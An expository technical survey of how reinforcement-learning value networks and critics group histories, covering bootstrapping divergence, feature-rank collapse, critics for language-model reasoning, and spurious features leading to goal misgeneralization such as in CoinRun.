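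Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, mapped 120,000 states for each of three Atari games and coloured the maps by features such as the ball's position. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the clusters differed in the ball's position and direction and in whether the agent had dug a tunnel through the bricks. A bug sometimes let the ball pass through an unfinished tunnel. The states where this happened formed their own cluster, with values as high as those of states with a finished tunnel. In Pacman, the clusters differed in their values and in the number of bricks left to collect.

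The maps from Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers, are harder to interpret. States in which the submarine carried a diver formed separate clusters, but the network didn't assign them higher values, and the agent sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies. A visible cluster therefore doesn't show that the network has learned the value of the feature its states share.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that one can't always infer from a t-SNE map how strongly the original data cluster. In one of its examples, the map shows two distinct clusters although all the original points are almost equally far apart. Outliers can also disappear, because t-SNE can't place a point very far from all the others.

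Some agreement between closeness and value is also built in. A DQN computes its action values as weighted sums of the entries in its last internal vector, so states with nearly equal vectors must have nearly equal values. The architecture doesn't force states with similar values but different images to end up close together, so the finding that they did is more informative. Even then, a map can't show whether the network treats two states alike because of their value or because of some other feature they share, which requires a test such as changing one feature at a time.

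### What memory allows a network to separate

Which histories a network can separate also depends on its type of memory.

A fixed window loses anything older than the last few observations. In a ten-step corridor, an agent with a window of four observations has only walls in its window when it reaches the junction. Its policy can't use the arrow and its critic can't use the prize, so the critic's best prediction is 2.75 every time.

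A recurrent network has no such cutoff, but once two histories lead to the same internal state, they stay merged for as long as the later observations and actions agree. The internal state usually has enough storage space, since 100 numbers with 16 bits each can take 2¹⁶⁰⁰ different values. Learning what to store is harder, because the reward comes long after the observation that mattered. If the training signal shrinks by 10% with each step back in time, only 0.5% is left after 50 steps.

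Ideally, the internal state would represent a belief, the probability of each possible hidden state given the history. Suppose the sign in the corridor is hard to read, and each look gives the correct direction 80% of the time. After two looks that both suggest "left", the probability of a left arrow is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. After one "left" and one "right", it is 0.5. The agent can track this without remembering each look by keeping a running total, the log-odds of a left arrow, which goes up by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for each "left" and down by the same amount for each "right".

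At the junction, the actor needs only the sign of this total. The critic also needs its size, because with a prize of 10, the best turn is worth 9.4 after two matching looks and 5 after two conflicting ones.

The successful networks in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* stored the hidden variable that mattered. But the cue was unambiguous, so they only had to remember it and never had to weigh uncertain evidence. The result therefore doesn't show that recurrent agents represent degrees of belief.

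A transformer can attend to every observation that fits into its context, so it doesn't need to select in advance which information to store. But it processes the history in a fixed number of layers, which may be too few to compute how a difference between two histories affects their values.

### Critics that read a text so far

This limit matters for language models, which now often learn to reason by reinforcement learning. The history is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds the next token (a word or part of a word). On math problems, the reward is typically 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so the value of an unfinished solution is the probability that the model will reach the correct answer from there. The critic is usually a copy of the language model whose last layer outputs a single number.

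In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested how well such critics work. From each step of a solution, they let the model finish 256 times and took the share of correct answers as the true value. They also sampled five next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the highest value to the best one. For most of training, the critic for a 7-billion-parameter model did hardly better than chance (20%).

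The critics seemed well trained by the usual measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in returns. A critic can do this just by telling easy problems from hard ones. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that ignores the solution and predicts 0.95 or 0.05 depending on the problem explains 81% of the variance, but gives all five next steps the same value. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most steps barely change the chance of success, so a critic that merges steps loses little accuracy overall, even though it misjudges the few that matter.

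The critic's errors grew towards the end of a solution. The VinePPO paper suggests that the critic had memorised typical openings, while later steps vary too much to memorise. VinePPO replaces the critic's estimate with an average over fresh samples, restarting the model from each step nine times by default. This again treats every history as unique, which is practical because a program can return to any point in a text by feeding the text up to that point back into the model. Each round of training took longer, but VinePPO matched ordinary PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the total training time.

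The problem persists in newer models. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked whether a critic's estimate moves in the right direction between two points in a solution. It did so 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last. In one example, the model's chance of success fell by 99 percentage points when it wrongly claimed that an equation had only one solution, but the critic's estimate rose by 4.

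Their remedy uses the same arithmetic as the running total for the sign. If h is the text so far and a is the next token, then

log-odds of success after a = log-odds before a + log [P(a | h, success) / P(a | h, failure)]

For example, if the chance of success is 50% and the next token is three times as common in successful solutions as in failed ones, the chance rises to 75%. An ordinary critic estimates the value of each unfinished text separately, whereas the TPPO critic outputs a number for each token, adds up the numbers and converts the total into a probability.

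With the language model held fixed, this raised the share of correct directions from 50.7% to 52.7%, still close to the 50% expected from guessing. Models trained with the new critic still scored 7.0 and 8.4 percentage points higher on mathematics than models trained with ordinary PPO. The critic's estimates were also closer to the true values throughout the solutions, which may matter more than the small gain in direction.

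In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) attribute critics' errors to the limited computation of a single pass. They cite a proof that computing values can be as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time. A transformer with a fixed number of layers is widely believed to be unable to solve the hardest of these problems in one pass. The proof concerns specially constructed tasks, so it doesn't show that school or competition mathematics is this hard. But their experiments also suggest that computation is the limit, since critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters had similar errors and the results varied a lot between random seeds.

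They therefore trained a critic that writes out its reasoning before it gives a score from 0 to 10. Its error fell as the model grew, and it was better at picking the best of several next steps:

| Number of next steps | Chance | One-pass critic | Critic that reasons first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 71% |
| 4 | 25% | 39% | 49% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20% | 33% |

The new critic also received the size and average success rate of the model it was judging, which helps because a value depends on which model will finish the solution. Without this information, the critic's mean squared error rose from 0.051 to 0.058, so the information explains only part of its accuracy. GPT-5, a much stronger model, made larger errors than the trained critic even with the same information, because it had not been trained on how often the judged model succeeds.

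Better value estimates modestly improved the language model. It averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4% with a one-pass critic and 50.2% with GRPO, a popular method without a critic. Each round of training took about twice as much compute as with ordinary PPO.

Researchers disagree about how much of the trouble lies in the critic itself. *Start Classifying* (2026) keeps the one-pass design but trains the critic by classification instead of fitting a single number. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) attributes the instability to the way the policy is updated, and reports that it lessens when each update is small and has low variance. It also reports that a frozen, calibrated critic from an ordinary PPO run was accurate enough over the later part of a solution to replace the reward. The policy trained with this critic's value as a continuous reward at first did better than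 with the real reward, but later lost the gain. One would expect this if the policy gradually finds texts that the critic wrongly groups with good solutions.

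## How learning from the network's own estimates changes the grouping

Most value networks learn by bootstrapping, so the target for one history contains the network's own estimate for the next. Because the two estimates share parameters, an update can move the target along with the estimate. How similarly the network represents successive histories therefore affects whether learning converges, and the moving targets also affect which histories it learns to represent similarly.

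### When the target runs away

Suppose one state always leads to another and there are no rewards, so both values should be 0. A model with a single weight gives the first state the value w and the second the value 2w. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, updating the first state towards the second gives

w ← w + 0.1 (0.9 · 2w − w) = 1.08w

If w starts at 1, it reaches about 2,200 after 100 such updates. Whenever the estimate rises by 1, its target rises by 1.8, so the estimate never catches up. If both states instead share the value w, the same update gives

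w ← w + 0.1 (0.9w − w) = 0.99w

and w shrinks towards 0.

The first model diverges only if the agent rarely updates the second state. If the episode ends after that state, an update there has a target of 0 and multiplies w by 0.6. This offsets the growth in w from six updates of the first state, but not from seven. An agent that learns from its own complete episodes updates both states equally often, so w converges. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset may never update the second state.

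With hard groups, repeatedly applying the Bellman update and averaging within groups leads to the same values from any starting point, although bad groups still give wrong values. If two sets of estimates differ by at most d, they differ by at most 0.9d after a Bellman update, because the rewards are the same and the next estimates are multiplied by 0.9. Averaging within groups can't increase the largest difference, so the two sets get closer with each repetition. The same argument applies to soft groups with fixed memberships, which also compute averages. It fails for the model with w and 2w because that model extrapolates. When it fits the first state exactly, a difference of 0.9d there becomes 1.8d at the second state, which is larger than the original d.

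Gordon (1995) and Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996) did early work on learning with grouped states. Russo (2020) writes in *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States* that the 1996 theory also holds for interpolators, a related class of approximations.

*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) shows the same instability in a slightly larger task. An agent moves forward one step at a time around a circle of 50 states, with a single reward at state 25. It updates only the first 40 states, so state 40's estimate depends on the next state's, which is never corrected directly. When each update spread widely and the discount factor was 0.99, the bootstrapped estimates diverged. The same model was stable when it learned from actual returns. Bootstrapping was also stable when updates hardly spread, but then the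 estimates for the other ten states stayed at 0. The agent needs updates to spread to estimate the values of those states, but that spread also makes the bootstrapped estimates diverge.

### Networks that update like lookup tables

In *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, Bengio, Pineau and Precup found that bootstrapped networks share too little between states, though one might expect them to share too much. They recorded an expert's play in three Atari games and trained networks on it. Some networks learned from fixed targets, such as the estimates of an already trained network, and others learned by Q-learning. After an update on one state, the researchers measured how much the error changed at states up to 30 steps earlier or later.

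With fixed targets, the error also fell at neighbouring states, especially those within about 10 steps. With Q-learning, this benefit was less than a tenth as large and faded faster with distance. Q-learning even slightly increased the error at neighbouring states with two of the optimisers. In one of the games, the gradients of neighbouring states became more similar as the targets relied less on the network's own estimates and more on actual returns.

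One proposed explanation is that errors in bootstrapped targets often point in different directions at neighbouring states. Suppose there are no rewards and no discounting, and an update moves all estimates about equally. If the estimates along an episode are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, each one is 1 below its target, so raising one helps the others too. If they are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the errors are just as large, but half the estimates should rise and half should fall, so an update that helps one half harms the other. In Ms. Pac-Man, networks played much worse when their updates spread widely across states and their errors often changed sign between neighbouring states.

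They also trained agents to classify images while seeing only an 8 × 8 window that they could move. The agents with less interference tended to have a larger gap between training and test performance, whereas ordinary image classifiers showed the reverse, with a correlation above 0.9. This is weaker evidence about bootstrapping because the correlation for the agents was low and ordinary regression without bootstrapping showed a similar pattern.

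Lyle and colleagues trace the lack of sharing to the order in which bootstrapping learns. Consider a table with two states that lead to each other, again with a discount factor of 0.9 and a step size of 0.1. If e₁ and e₂ are the errors of the two estimates, updating both gives

e₁ ← 0.9e₁ + 0.09e₂ and e₂ ← 0.9e₂ + 0.09e₁

Each update multiplies the average error by 0.99 and the difference between the errors by 0.81. After ten updates, 90% of the average error remains, but 12% of the difference. If the targets were actual returns, both would shrink to 35% over the same ten updates.

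A network trained by bootstrapping generally learns how the values of successive states differ before it learns how high those values are overall. To fit these early targets, it has to separate neighbouring states, and it may keep separating them after the targets become smoother. In a small test, Lyle and colleagues trained networks first on targets that fluctuated rapidly and then on a real value function. These networks predicted poorly at states between the ones used in training.

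To measure sharing in full-size agents, they made a separate training step on each transition in a recorded batch and noted how the estimate changed at every state in the batch, which gives a square matrix. Ignoring small components, the rank of this matrix equals the number of states if each update changes only the estimate for its own state, as in a lookup table. The rank is 1 if all updates change the estimates in the same pattern.

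In Atari games with frequent rewards, the update rank started low and rose considerably within about 5 million frames. The trained networks generalized less between states than networks with random weights. Without rewards, the rank stayed low, as the theory predicts, because the targets had no sharp changes for the network to fit.

The team then compared policy and value networks on Procgen, with ten training levels per game. When the two networks were separate, the critic had the highest update rank in every game early in training. The actors had the lowest, although some overtook the critic later. The measurement may exaggerate this gap, because the policy matrix contains the sizes of changes in action probabilities, which are never negative, whereas value changes can have either sign. A matrix without negative entries usually has one dominant component, which makes the others more likely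 to fall below the cutoff.

### Copying the result into a fresh network

If the early targets cause the damage, a new network that is never trained on them should do better. Lyle and colleagues trained Atari agents for 50 million frames and then trained new networks to copy them, with as many updates as an agent would make in 10 million frames. Some networks copied the agent's final value for every action, and others copied its choice of action.

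Both kinds of copy changed their action less often than the original when noise was added to the image. The agents that copied the original's choices were the most robust, and they matched or nearly matched its score in three of four games. In Procgen, the copies imitated PPO's policy instead of a value function. They scored clearly higher than the original on new levels in five games, and in the other games their gap between training and new levels was no larger than the original's.

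These experiments don't separate the effect of bootstrapping from that of changing targets in general, because a copy avoids both. Brown and colleagues also got better results in poker by training a new network in each iteration, even though their targets contained no value estimates of this kind. A copy also learns the original's mistake if the original gives the same output for two histories that need different ones.

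### Features that lose dimensions

A different line of work found too little separation. It looks at a value network's features, the last internal vector φ(h, a), from which the network computes its estimate as a weighted sum. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many independent directions these vectors use. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of a batch of feature vectors indicate how strongly the batch uses each direction. The effective rank is the smallest k for which

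(σ₁ + … + σₖ) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 0.99

where d is the length of the vectors. For singular values of 10, 1, 0.05 and 0.05, it is 2.

With Q-learning on fixed Atari datasets, the effective rank of the network's features often fell to between 20 and 100, out of a possible 512. A dataset four times as large didn't prevent this. In a small grid task with a known Q*, a weighted sum of the features fitted Q* worse as the rank fell, so the network had lost distinctions needed to represent Q*.

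The rank still collapsed when the team started each round of fitting with a fresh network, but not when they replaced bootstrapped targets with actual returns. They concluded that bootstrapping was the main cause, because gradient descent tends to produce features with few directions and each round fits targets that the previous round has already simplified.

They also added a penalty that keeps the largest and smallest singular values close together. On fixed datasets, the penalty improved a DQN in all 16 games tested, by a median of 74.5%. With CQL, a method that lowers the values of actions missing from the data, it helped in 11 games, with a median gain of 14.1%. For agents that collected their own data, it raised the median score of one algorithm by 20.6% and lowered the DQN's by 11.5%. They describe the penalty as treating a symptom.

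Features with a low rank can still separate histories into many groups. Eight histories can have eight different feature vectors that all lie on one line through the origin, which gives a rank of 1. At the junction in the corridor, Q* has four groups, but two directions are enough to represent it, one for the prize if the arrow points left and one for the prize if it points right.

### Successive histories that become too similar

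In *DR3*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) looked more directly at the pairs that bootstrapping connects. They tracked the inner product φ(h, a) · φ(h′, a′) between the features of one step and those of the next. It kept growing during Q-learning on a fixed dataset, even after the average value estimate had settled. They call this feature co-adaptation.

It can cause the same divergence as in the two-state example. They proved that learning with fixed features fails to converge if

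Σ φ(h, a) · φ(h′, a′) ≥ (1/γ) Σ φ(h, a) · φ(h, a)

over the dataset. In the example, the features are 1 and 2, so the left side is 2 and the right side is 1/0.9 = 1.11.

The inner products grew when the target used a newly sampled action from the same policy, but stayed low, much as in ordinary regression, when it used the next action recorded in the dataset. Both versions bootstrap and estimate the same values, so bootstrapping alone didn't cause the growth. Only the version with newly sampled actions uses pairs of histories and actions that the network never trains on.

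Their theory offers an explanation. Under a simplified model of the noise in gradient descent, training favours solutions with a low value of

Σ [|∇Q(h, a)|² − γ ∇Q(h, a) · ∇Q(h′, a′)]

The first term also appears in ordinary regression and favours small gradients. The second favours similar gradients at successive steps. If every next pair is also a training input, the first term limits the second. Otherwise, the network can reduce the sum by making the inner products large.

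The remedy, DR3, adds the inner products to the training loss as a penalty. The table shows normalised scores over 17 Atari games, averaged over training. REM combines several value estimates.

| Dataset | CQL | CQL with DR3 | REM | REM with DR3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| random 1% of a DQN's experience | 43.7 | 56.9 | 4.0 | 16.5 |
| random 5% | 78.1 | 105.7 | 25.9 | 60.2 |
| first 10% | 59.3 | 65.8 | 53.3 | 73.8 |

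DR3 also prevented the collapse in rank, although it includes no term that rewards a high rank. Scores still fell from their peak in long runs, but less than without DR3. In another test, training started from a network that already played well and had low inner products. Its play immediately got worse and the inner products rose, but the training loss stayed small, so monitoring the loss alone would not have revealed the problem.

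### Later doubts about feature rank

Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, tested whether low rank is correlated with poor performance. They found a correlation with one algorithm and a narrow range of settings, but it disappeared when they added other models and a wider range of settings. Some networks with a collapsed rank played as well as the best ones, and some with a high rank played badly.

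The link between effective rank and score depended heavily on the activation function, which determines how each unit responds to its input. A ReLU unit outputs 0 whenever its input is negative, and it can end up doing so for every history. Such dead units contribute nothing to the features, so the effective rank can't exceed the number of live units. Tanh units don't die in this way. In the game Gravitar, ReLU networks with an above-median rank scored 1.15 higher on a normalised scale than the rest, whereas for tanh networks the difference was 0.19. In Asterix, the difference was 0.09 for ReLU networks and 0.01 for tanh networks.

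Networks trained without bootstrapping, only to imitate the actions in the data, also collapsed in rank when the learning rate was high, although bootstrapped networks did so at lower learning rates. At the usual settings, the imitating networks had a much higher rank than the DQNs but scored lower and were less robust to shifted or rescaled images. Adding a strong training objective to raise the rank made the agents perform worse.

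This makes rank a poor guide to whether a network groups histories well, though it doesn't refute the gains from the earlier penalties. Rank only counts the directions that survive, so it doesn't distinguish losing the direction for the wall colour, which is harmless, from losing the one for the arrow, which is harmful.

In the ReLU networks studied, rank typically went through three phases. It fell sharply within the first few updates, while the agent learned simple behaviour. It then rose as the agent learned to earn high returns. In long runs, rank and performance often both collapsed as units died. Some runs never reached the last phase, and others never left the first because the learning rate was too low or the data too poor.

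### Whether networks can share too much and too little

The evidence for too much sharing and for too little mostly comes from different measures. Feature rank describes only the last layer's vectors, but an update also changes the earlier layers. Even when the features of all histories lie on one line, giving a rank of 1, an update can move one history's features along that line without moving the others, so the network can still update like a lookup table.

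The settings also differ. Lyle and colleagues mainly studied agents that kept collecting new data, and found that sharing decreased early in training, whereas the worst collapses in feature rank came after many updates on a fixed dataset. A network could go through both, first separating histories too much and later losing the capacity to separate them. The thesis *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* connects the two by treating memorisation of early targets as a subtle form of capacity loss, in which a network becomes less able to fit new targets.

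The results on successive steps are harder to reconcile. Bengio and colleagues found little helpful interference between neighbours, while Kumar and colleagues found in *DR3* that their inner products grew. The actions may explain part of the difference, because the inner products grew when the next action was missing from the data, whereas Bengio and colleagues took neighbours from recorded play. Inner products also grow when the vectors just get longer. If a target moves with its estimate, the error hardly falls even though the two share a lot, so a small reduction in error doesn't prove that they share little.

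St-Arnaud and colleagues analysed infinitely wide networks in 2026. The inner products of gradients never change in these networks, so sharing could not be lost and co-adaptation could not grow. Both effects must come from changes in the features during training, so a theory that holds the features fixed can explain why estimates diverge but not how the groups change.

### Values and policies with fixed groups

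Fixing the groups by hand removes these changes, and hard groups also prevent divergence. But when the grouping is poor, bootstrapping can still make the agent lose more reward than necessary. Russo compared methods that use the same hard groups by their regret per step, which is the average reward the agent loses at each step compared with the best policy. Here ε is the largest difference between action values within a group.

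Policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly to increase its expected return, lose at most ε per step once they converge. Approximate value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to the grouped values, can lose an amount proportional to ε/(1 − γ). So can approximate policy iteration, which alternates between estimating the current policy's values and switching to the actions that look best. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100 when γ = 0.99 and 1,000 when γ = 0.999.

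The difference comes from the quantity each method improves, not from the groups, since grouped values and grouped policies can express the same behaviour. Policy gradient improves the actual return, while the other methods reduce errors in value estimates, which may have little to do with choosing good actions. Russo shows that policy iteration becomes equivalent to a policy gradient method when it weights errors by how often the current policy visits each state and also changes the policy gradually; the weighting alone isn't enough.

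The result ignores sampling noise and assumes that episodes start from a wide variety of states, which a designer can arrange in a simulator. Value-based learning isn't always worse. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2019) proved in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States* that a version of Q-learning with optimistic estimates also approaches a regret of at most ε per step, regardless of episode length.

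Jong and Stone's four-state task shows how the two approaches can differ. Q-learning that ignored the variable Y chose action B at the start and earned 2 instead of 3. Now let a policy with the same groups take A at the start with probability p, and B at the second step with probability q. Its expected return is

3p + (1 − p)(1 + q)

Raising p increases the expected return at a rate of 2 − q, which is at least 1. Policy gradient therefore moves towards p = 1 and earns 3, without distinguishing the good state from the poor one. However, an actor can lose this advantage if it learns from a bootstrapped critic that also ignores Y, because B then looks better again.

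## When the network groups by a feature that only coincided with the right one

Even with exact targets and unlimited data, an agent can learn the wrong groups if two features always change together in training. Suppose that in every training episode the corridor has blue walls when the arrow points left and green walls when it points right. Then only four of the eight histories at the junction occur. Two policies handle all four correctly, one that turns the way the arrow pointed and one that turns left after blue walls and right after green ones.

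The two policies take the same action in every training episode, so they earn the same reward, and more training on such episodes can't favour either. They differ in the four histories that training left out:

| Walls after training | Policy that groups by arrow | Policy that groups by wall colour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| always match the arrow | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| independent of the arrow | 5.5 | 2.75 |
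| always the opposite of the arrow | 5.5 | 0 |

Grouping by wall colour satisfies policy-irrelevance on the histories that occurred in training. The criterion has to hold for every history the agent may meet, but training covers only some of them. This differs from the case of an input that never varied, because here the network gets plenty of evidence that wall colour predicts the reward.

In the linear model for left turns, the arrow's weight was 2.75. If the arrow and wall inputs always have the same sign and all weights start at zero, training splits this weight equally between them, just as it split the constant when the walls were always blue. In a corridor with a left arrow and green walls, their contributions cancel, and the agent values both turns equally.

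Now suppose the walls fill more of the image, so that their input is +2 or −2 instead of +1 or −1. The gradient for their weight is twice as large, so the weight grows to twice the size of the arrow's, and it multiplies an input that is also twice as large. The walls therefore contribute four times as much as the arrow, 2.2 compared with 0.55. This agent turns right after a left arrow and green walls, even though its training error is the same as before.

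### A scoreboard, a previous action and a coin

In an early example with neural networks, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of the video game Sonic The Hedgehog, rewarding them for moving right (*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*). Maps of the pixels that most affected the policy highlighted the timer in the corner and background objects such as clouds. Both indicate progress. The background, for example, scrolls backwards as the character moves forwards.

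Agents that saw only the scoreboard, which includes the timer, still reached the training target of 5,000 points. When the team blacked out the scoreboard during training, the average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40. Training with the scoreboard visible therefore somewhat hurt performance on new levels. The pixel maps don't show whether the agents ignored the terrain or used it alongside the scoreboard.

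To isolate the cause, Song and colleagues built tasks in which only the observation changed between levels. One part of the observation encoded the state the same way in every level, and another part encoded it differently in each. A linear policy trained on a single level can act optimally there using either part or any mixture of the two, but only a policy that ignores the level-specific part works in other levels. They proved that, in a simplified one-step task, gradient descent can't remove the policy's dependence on that part.

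In imitation learning, where a network learns to copy an expert's actions, giving the network an additional input can make it perform worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a driving network that sees the dashboard. A brake light on the dashboard comes on whenever the expert brakes, so the network can predict most of the braking from the light and ignore a pedestrian in front of the car. When this network drives, it never starts to brake, because the light stays off until the car is already braking.

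The experiments used two control tasks and three Atari games. Some networks received the expert's previous action as an extra input, which in the games appeared as a number on the screen. These networks either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as networks without the extra input, or never did as well. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions on held-out data more accurately but scored lower when they played. Since the networks were otherwise identical, the extra input must have caused the worse performance. The experiments don't show directly which parts of the image the networks stopped using.

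de Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment by other researchers, in which some networks could see the car's past positions. These networks had a lower prediction error on held-out data, but they drove about half as far and needed 2.9 interventions on average instead of 1.3. The cause is less certain here, because a record of past positions contains much more than the previous action.

A reinforcement learning agent trains on its own actions, so repeating the last one would earn it less reward. However, its behaviour can create new coincidences, which *Bad Habits* (2023) calls policy confounding. Suppose the corridor is wide, and the agent has come to walk on the left side after a left arrow and on the right side after a right arrow. Its position then predicts the correct turn, so the network no longer needs to remember the arrow. An agent that relies on its position will turn the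 wrong way if an obstacle forces it to the other side. *Breaking Habits* (2025) contrasts this with confusion in imitation learning, where the learner doesn't help create the correlation. A designer who inspects only the environment won't find such a coincidence, because it doesn't exist until the agent has formed the habit.

The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a platform game in the Procgen suite. The agent starts at the left of each level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new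 situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

The actor and the critic relied on different features. Over 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall at the end permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. This fits an actor that learned to move right and a critic that learned to assign high value to being at the wall.

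The actor didn't ignore the coin completely, since it missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't observe it. The experiments ruled out the wall as the actor's goal, but other explanations for its behaviour remain possible. The experiments also don't explain why training favoured position over the coin. Langosco and colleagues suggest that networks tend to learn goals that are simpler or that give more frequent feedback.

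Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether a CoinRun agent's internal vector represents the coin. They trained a second policy to decide when an expert should take over. When this policy was given the game image, it called the expert 11.4% of the time with the coin in view and never without it. When it was given only the agent's internal vector, it called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin in view and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. They conclude that the vector doesn't represent the coin. This evidence is indirect, because the second policy may not have used everything the vector contained, but it agrees with the result for the critic.

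### Which of two matching features a network uses

Networks tend to use whichever feature is easier to extract. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes classifiers trained on data with two features. The researchers controlled how reliably each feature predicted the label and how easily a network could extract it. When both features predicted the label 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the one that was easier to extract. If the difference in ease was large enough, they did so even when that feature was less reliable.

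A feature can also be easier to learn because the rule for using it is simpler. Suppose the sign in the corridor showed two symbols, and the correct turn was left if they matched and right if they didn't. Neither symbol alone would predict the turn, but the wall colour would. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a classification task of this kind. The label depends on whether two inputs match, and a third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label in all but a share λ of the examples.

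They proved that in a network with one hidden layer, the weights for the shortcut grow first, and exponentially fast. Soon the network classifies most examples correctly by a large margin m. The gradient from an example is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is below 1% for m = 5, so these examples barely change the weights from then on, and the weights for the correct rule stay small. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut holds and 0% on those where it fails. This happens with roughly as much data as the network would need to learn the correct rule if there were no shortcut.

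The proof requires λ to shrink towards 0 as the number of inputs grows. For a constant λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar give preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the correct rule but keeps the shortcut in a separate set of hidden units.

Learning order only partly explains why an easier feature dominates a network's internal vectors. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trains networks on the harder feature until they have mastered it, and only then on the easier one. This narrows the gap between the two features, but the easier one still dominates.

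In reinforcement learning, earlier goals can influence later ones. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them to find a second object. In tests with 276 pairs of objects, the agents usually valued shape more than colour. Features of the first object kept their value after the second stage of training, even if the second object didn't have them. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have.

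A simple model by Brown and Young reproduces this. An object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the values of the current goal's features until they sum to a fixed level. If that level is 10 and all features are equally easy to learn, training on a red cross makes red and cross worth 5 each. If the next goal is a red ring, red already provides 5, so training adds 2.5 each to red and ring. Cross is then worth 5 and ring only 2.5, so the agent would tend to choose a blue cross over a blue ring, although its latest goal was a ring.

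The order of the stages explains only a small part of the agents' preferences overall, since a version of the model that ignored the order predicted them almost as well. All agents had the same architecture, and each training sequence used only one random seed.

Some networks prefer colour to shape. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reports on more than 1,000 agents trained in a simplified version of that maze. It attributes the preference to agents detecting the goal through one colour channel, a choice it describes as arbitrary. Retraining with a different random seed could change the preference. Image classifiers in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) were more consistent and preferred colour to orientation.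 The paper's explanation is that far more parameter settings correspond to simple cues than to complex ones.

A network's architecture also affects which feature it relies on. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) uses images that combine a handwritten digit with a photo, either of which predicts the label. Networks with ordinary ReLU units relied mostly on the digit. Changing only the activation function could shift this reliance towards either the digit or the photo, but with enough training the networks again relied mainly on simple features.

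Song and colleagues tested three image networks on observations that contained only the level-specific part. The smallest network could memorise 30 levels, the middle one could memorise two but not five, and the largest couldn't memorise two. The largest also generalised best in CoinRun, so a network with more parameters doesn't necessarily rely more on coincidences.

The skills a language-model agent has already learned can affect which coincidences it picks up. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from running code. In one version, every factual question carried a tag that looked like an entry in a web index. When they later added this tag to grade-school mathematics problems, the share of problems on which the agent searched rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy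 hardly changed (83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without), so a reward for correct answers barely penalises the extra searches.

Attaching tags that suggested code to the mathematics problems in training had no comparable effect on the use of code for factual questions. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, but accuracy on mathematics stayed flat. Yang and colleagues infer that a shortcut forms only for a tool the agent has learned to use well. The meaning of the tag also mattered. Code-like tags on factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points.

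### How much variation is enough

The direct remedy is to vary the coincident feature during training. If the walls don't match the arrow in a fraction α of episodes, the policy that follows the colour loses 5.5α on average. At α = 2%, the average loss is only 0.11 out of 5.5, which is easy to overlook in noisy returns.

In the linear model with equally strong inputs, any nonzero share α of mismatched episodes is eventually enough for the model to learn which of the two features matters, but a small share takes a long time. The model learns the sum of the two weights at a rate proportional to 1 − α and their difference at a rate proportional to α. With 2% mismatched episodes, it therefore learns which feature matters 49 times more slowly than it learns that the two matter together. With 10%, it is 9 times slower. Training can easily end after the model has learned the sum but before it has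 learned the difference.

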